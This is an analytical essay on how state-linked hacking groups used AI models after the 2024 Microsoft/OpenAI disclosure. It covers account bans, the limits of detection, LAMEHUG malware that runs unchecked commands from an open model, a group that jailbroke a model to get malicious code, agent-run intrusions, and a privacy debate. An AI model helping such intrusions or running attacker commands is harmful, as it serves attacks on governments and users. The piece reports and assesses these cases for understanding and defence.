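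Coral Sleet, another North Korean group, went further, using agents to create fake company websites, set up servers, and test and deploy malicious code. It got some of that code by "jailbreaking" a model, or bypassing its safeguards. Microsoft's analysts recognised that AI had helped write one piece of the group's malware by the green tick and red cross emojis in the code. Microsoft had not yet seen attackers use agents on a large scale, which it attributed mainly to the agents' unreliability and the operational risks of using them. It described malware that queries a model while running as "experimental and uneven".

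By September 2026, a better-known group had also been reported using a language model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One of them matched Midnight Blizzard, the suspected Russian group that had earlier broken into Microsoft executives' emails. The group used Claude against more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations, according to Martin (2026) in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*. The hackers compromised hotel Wi-Fi providers and redirected travellers to servers they controlled. Basu's *Anthropic report* (2026) describes another operation, linked to Iran, that used Claude to help target US naval forces.

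Anthropic's findings also cover the hackers whom Thacker's argument leaves out. The headline of Riley (2026), *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*, sums up the company's view. If that is right, the people gaining most from AI have far fewer resources than the five groups had. OpenAI's October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, covers Russian and Iranian propaganda, so it does not update OpenAI's earlier finding on hacking.

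### What was true in 2024 and what is true now

State-affiliated groups were already using AI for translation, scripting and phishing in 2023, and they now also use AI agents in real intrusions. Microsoft's claim that it had found no significant attack was probably true when written, but by November 2025 at the latest it was no longer true of state hacking with AI in general. The claim literally covered only the models that Microsoft and OpenAI monitored, so the two large espionage campaigns that Anthropic disclosed, which used Claude, do not contradict it.

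Whether the claim about novel techniques still holds depends on what counts as a technique. Redirecting hotel guests to a hostile server doesn't require AI, but having an AI agent do most of the work of a campaign against 30 organisations was a new way to run an attack.

OpenAI's claim has held up differently because it concerned only GPT-4, which the red-team experts had tested by early 2023. The claim was defensible for GPT-4 as a chatbot, but by April 2024 the Illinois experiments had made it doubtful for GPT-4 as an agent. It never applied to later models, so quoting "limited, incremental" as a finding about current AI misuses it.

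It remains unclear how common the more advanced uses are. Anthropic chose its September cases because they were the most notable and novel it had found, and cautioned that they were not typical misuse. Martin pointed out that the company published no broader figures on how much misuse it detects.

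## What closing the accounts did and did not show

OpenAI closed an undisclosed number of accounts it had linked to five groups. Commentators questioned how much of the groups' AI use the companies had seen, whether the closures would slow anyone down, and how outsiders could check any of this. Some distrusted Microsoft's motives. The security writer Bruce Schneier was more concerned about the privacy of ordinary users.

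### How much the companies could see

CyberScoop gave the companies credit for linking prompts to well-known hackers, but judged that they had probably caught only "a slice" of the groups' experiments. If Fancy Bear (Forest Blizzard) was willing to try models that OpenAI watched fairly closely, it was probably also trying open-source ones that are harder to watch. In CPO Magazine's *Microsoft*, AppOmni researcher Joseph Thacker named Mixtral as an open-weight model that he thought attackers could use at scale.

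The companies had not claimed full coverage. Microsoft called its five profiles a sample, and its claim about attacks covered only the models it monitored. The companies probably also missed little serious hacking with open-weight models in February 2024, since eight such models failed every test in the Illinois experiments. Open-weight models could still have helped with translations and simple scripts, and the five groups wanted a lot of that kind of help.

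Later evidence on Forest Blizzard supports CyberScoop's guess, at least for 2025. On 10 July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, received reports of suspicious emails to government bodies, according to The Hacker News (2025). The emails came from compromised accounts, impersonated ministry officials and carried malware that CERT-UA named LAMEHUG. SSSCIP, the Ukrainian agency that runs CERT-UA, linked the attacks with "moderate confidence" to APT28, another name for Forest Blizzard, in *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025). MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026) makes the same attribution without that qualification.

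LAMEHUG depends on a language model for the commands it runs. It sends built-in plain-English instructions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and runs the Windows commands it gets back on the victim's computer without checking them. One instruction is for commands that collect details of the machine and its network, and another is for commands that copy the user's documents into a single folder. The malware then sends what it has gathered to the attackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes LAMEHUG, which Google had identified in June, as the first malware its analysts had seen query a language model in a live operation.

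If the attribution is right, Forest Blizzard was using a model outside OpenAI's control within a year and a half of the February 2024 report. This doesn't show whether it was already doing so when OpenAI closed its accounts. The instructions also cover only simple tasks, and a GRU hacker could easily have written the commands by hand. The hackers may have left them to a model so that antivirus software would have fewer fixed commands to recognise.

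How the hackers reached the model is a bigger problem for Microsoft's 2024 detection method than which model they chose. LAMEHUG reached Qwen through Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and could in principle have noticed the requests. But the requests came from victims' computers, and Google thinks they probably used stolen access tokens. Microsoft had started from equipment it already associated with a group, whereas here neither the internet address nor the account would have pointed to the GRU.

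Even when attackers use ChatGPT, OpenAI may see only part of what they are doing. In October 2025 Ben Nimmo, principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team, told reporters that investigators get "just a glimpse" of how attackers use any one model, because many now use several. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* gives the example of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to refine phishing automation they wanted to run on DeepSeek, a Chinese model.

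OpenAI had described a similar case in February 2025. Accounts that probably belonged to people in China were using ChatGPT to fix code for a tool that would search social media for calls to protest, among other things. According to the code, the tool would run mostly on one of Meta's Llama models, and OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had used it. OpenAI learned about the tool and the Llama model only because the account holders had brought the code to ChatGPT.

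### What the groups did next

Microsoft wrote in its profile of each group that all of the group's accounts and assets had been disabled. OpenAI referred more carefully to the "identified" accounts, since it could close only the ones it had found. CPO Magazine called the closures "likely only a short-term disruption" because new accounts are easy to get.

That seems to have been right for Emerald Sleet. A year later, OpenAI's *Cyber threat actors* (2025) reported another round of bans after a tip from an industry partner. Some of the accounts showed methods consistent with Emerald Sleet's, while others were potentially related to a second North Korean group, Sapphire Sleet. The users wanted help with a program for guessing the passwords of Windows computers that allow remote access, code to get around security warnings, and phishing aimed at cryptocurrency investors.

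These requests are more aggressive than the searches for experts and draft messages in Emerald Sleet's 2024 profile. They don't show that Emerald Sleet had become more aggressive, because OpenAI did not separate the two groups' requests and called the link to North Korea only potential. OpenAI also reported that the models had either refused or offered nothing new.

Emerald Sleet turned up again in September 2025. The South Korean security firm Genians found that suspected North Korean hackers had used ChatGPT to help fake a South Korean military identity card (Lee, 2025, *North Korean hackers used ChatGPT to help forge deepfake ID*). The researchers believed the hackers were Kimsuky, the more common name for Emerald Sleet. The South China Morning Post, which carried the same Bloomberg story, reported that the fake card was meant to make a phishing email more convincing and that the email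 linked to malware that could take data from the recipient's device.

Forest Blizzard also kept working. Besides the LAMEHUG attacks, the group ran a campaign, described in an April 2026 Microsoft report, that compromised home and small-office routers to redirect their users' traffic. Microsoft's February 2024 post, which says that all of the group's accounts and assets "have been disabled", now links to that report in its profile of the group.

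None of this contradicts what OpenAI had promised. It had admitted that it would not stop every instance of misuse, and claimed only that its work made it harder for attackers to stay undetected. A ban hinders a group somewhat, since to return it needs a new account and, if it is careful, equipment that Microsoft hasn't linked to it. Neither company tried to estimate how much a ban hinders a group, but it can't be very much for an agency with the GRU's resources.

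The leads investigators get from watching an account may be more useful than banning it. In the February 2025 case, hackers debugging code for Apple computers revealed web addresses where they kept malware that security firms apparently did not know about. OpenAI submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and several firms' products now reliably detect the files.

Google was similarly lucky when an Iranian group asked the company's Gemini model for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. This helped Google Threat Intelligence Group disrupt the wider campaign. In a case OpenAI named ScopeCreep, an attacker used OpenAI's models to write malware faster. That exposed the malware to OpenAI early on, and the company's partners took down the online repository that held it.

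Investigators get these benefits only if they see the activity before they end it, so a provider that closes an account gives up a source of information. The companies did not say how they handled this trade-off in 2024. Microsoft described Salmon Typhoon's use of models "throughout 2023", which could mean that the companies watched the group for months or that they found old records late. Neither company reported that the five groups' accounts had led it to new malware or servers, so the best evidence that such monitoring is useful comes from later cases.

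### Checking the story from outside

Neither Tom Burt of Microsoft nor Bob Rotsted of OpenAI would tell Satter how many accounts OpenAI had suspended or how much activity it had found. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft thwart "state-affiliated" attackers' malicious use of AI* put the number of accounts at five, but OpenAI had written that it disrupted five *actors*, each of which could have had many accounts.

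What the companies published is consistent with either one account per group or a hundred. A single account might mean one curious officer was trying out a chatbot, while a hundred would suggest that whole teams had adopted it.

They also left out the prompts and any data about the accounts. Satter's article doesn't explain why, but there are good reasons to withhold some of this. A group that learned which email address or payment card had exposed it would avoid repeating the mistake. Prompts might name intended victims or give other attackers ideas.

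Withholding the number of accounts is harder to justify. Hackers can count their own closed accounts, so they would learn very little from a published total, and even less from a combined total for all five groups.

Later publications were somewhat more open. OpenAI wrote in February 2025 that it had banned "dozens" of accounts in a fake-employment scheme that resembled North Korean operations. In its March 2026 study, Microsoft reported disrupting "thousands of accounts" connected with fraudulent IT workers, but did not specify that these were accounts for AI services. Microsoft also included sample prompts, such as a request for 100 Greek names, to illustrate what hackers might type. Google printed LAMEHUG's instructions word for word, which was easier because they came from the malware itself and not from a customer's account.

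China's denial is hard to assess for the same reason. In the remarks Satter quoted, embassy spokesperson Liu Pengyu called for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI but did not address any particular finding. The companies had not published evidence that would settle the matter, and one commenter on Schneier's blog wondered if they were bluffing.

Later evidence makes a bluff very unlikely. CERT-UA and Genians, neither of which took part in the February 2024 report, have since linked two of the report's five groups to language models. Google, a competitor of OpenAI with its own records, has also seen state-backed hackers from China, Iran and North Korea use Gemini throughout their operations. None of this confirms what any group typed into ChatGPT in 2023, and the companies are still the only source for that.

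### Microsoft's motives

Gary McGraw complained that Microsoft was selling defences against a problem it was helping to create. His complaint is about where the company puts its effort and doesn't dispute the findings. Amit Yoran, the chief executive of the security firm Tenable, didn't dispute them either. "Of course bad actors are using large-language models," he told Bajak, adding that "that decision was made when Pandora's Box was opened". Bajak reported the remark alongside criticism that OpenAI had released ChatGPT irresponsibly fast in 2022. On that view, the companies' findings are true, but they deserve little praise for discovering a predictable result of their own decision.

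Microsoft's technical post promotes Copilot for Security in its second paragraph, before discussing any of the hackers, and the companion issue of Cyber Signals advertises the product at greater length. CPO Magazine called the findings "something of an advertisement" for Microsoft's security business and its partnership with OpenAI, but also found them frank and useful.

A motive is a reason to ask for better evidence, but it doesn't by itself show that a finding is false. Microsoft's interest in selling security software doesn't even predict its findings very well. A company that wanted only to frighten people into buying such software would hardly have stressed that it had found no significant attacks and no particularly novel techniques. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI also gave it a reason to play down the threat, so anyone who dismisses the findings because of Microsoft's interests has to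 explain which interest shaped them.

The companies' motives are more likely to have affected what they chose to publish. All five groups work for governments that the United States regards as adversaries. Roger Grimes of the security training company KnowBe4 told CPO Magazine that the US was "for sure" using advanced AI in its own hacking, and that any country capable of it would do the same. He offered no evidence, but he is very likely right. The February 2024 report is therefore a poor guide to which countries' hackers use AI, even if everything in it is accurate.

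Other readers were glad of the information. Some people who worry about the risks of AI had predicted for years that attackers would use language models for things like spear-phishing. They valued the disclosure as tangible evidence because it connected such misuse with named groups. It is evidence that attackers tried these things, but not that the attempts did any harm.

### Whether the companies were spying

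Six days after the announcement, Schneier (2024) argued in *Microsoft Is Spying on Users of Its AI Tools* that the companies could have known what the hackers were doing only if they "spy on chatbot sessions". He assumed the terms of service allowed this, but said he had not read them. The announcement did not surprise him, but he took it as confirmation that AI companies were watching everyone.

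Several readers objected in the post's comments. One suggested that investigators might have detected the hackers in some other way and only then noticed that they were using language models. Another guessed that the companies checked where connections came from and looked more closely at the suspicious ones.

These replies fit Microsoft's technical post, in which the company traced the activity to infrastructure it already knew. Schneier quoted from Microsoft's Cyber Signals instead and did not discuss that explanation.

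Later cases show that investigators can connect an account with hackers without starting from its conversations. In one, OpenAI said, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address reportedly also used for phishing. In another, an outside source told OpenAI that the group SweetSpecter was sending malicious emails, some to OpenAI employees.

Schneier was therefore wrong that reading chats was the only way to find the hackers. But to know what they asked, a person or a program had to examine the conversations. OpenAI was fairly open about this, writing that its investigators use its own models to "analyze how adversaries are interacting with our platform" and to assess their intentions.

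The dispute is about whose conversations the companies examine, and when. Opening an account after a specific lead resembles a search based on suspicion. Scanning every conversation in the hope of finding a spy would be mass surveillance, even if software did it. The February 2024 report describes opening accounts after a lead but doesn't mention scanning every conversation. The reader who suggested that detection had begun elsewhere recognized this difference. To look into flagged sessions, the companies must be technically able to look into any session, but that doesn't prove they examine everyone's.

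Schneier returned to the subject in June 2024 with Barath Raghavan, in the essay *Online Privacy and Overfishing*, which appears on Schneier on Security. They answered a different objection, that it is unfair to call it spying when cloud companies monitor their users, because everyone expects them to. They compared this attitude to a mistake that the scientist Daniel Pauly identified in 1995 among fisheries researchers. Each generation of researchers judged the decline in fish stocks against the level when they started their careers, so each decline looked small, though the total loss was disastrous.

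Schneier and Raghavan argued that people judge privacy in the same way, against whatever was normal when they were young. In the United States this has legal consequences, because the Supreme Court ties the right to privacy to what people can reasonably expect. If companies watch their customers more and customers get used to it, the legal protection may shrink. Schneier and Raghavan wanted regulators to work out a healthy level of privacy and set limits accordingly, much as fisheries scientists now try to work out a sustainable catch.

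This is a good answer to people who think monitoring is acceptable because it is normal, but it doesn't address the point about infrastructure. The essay still calls spying on users "the natural conclusion" and does not consider whether the investigation began with servers Microsoft already knew about. Someone could accept its whole argument about shifting expectations and still think OpenAI was right to open a particular account after Microsoft had connected it with the GRU.

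How reassuring that is depends on how often such leads are wrong. Microsoft's leads could have pointed to innocent customers as well as hackers, for instance if a group was working through someone else's compromised computer. Neither company disclosed how many accounts OpenAI examined and left open.
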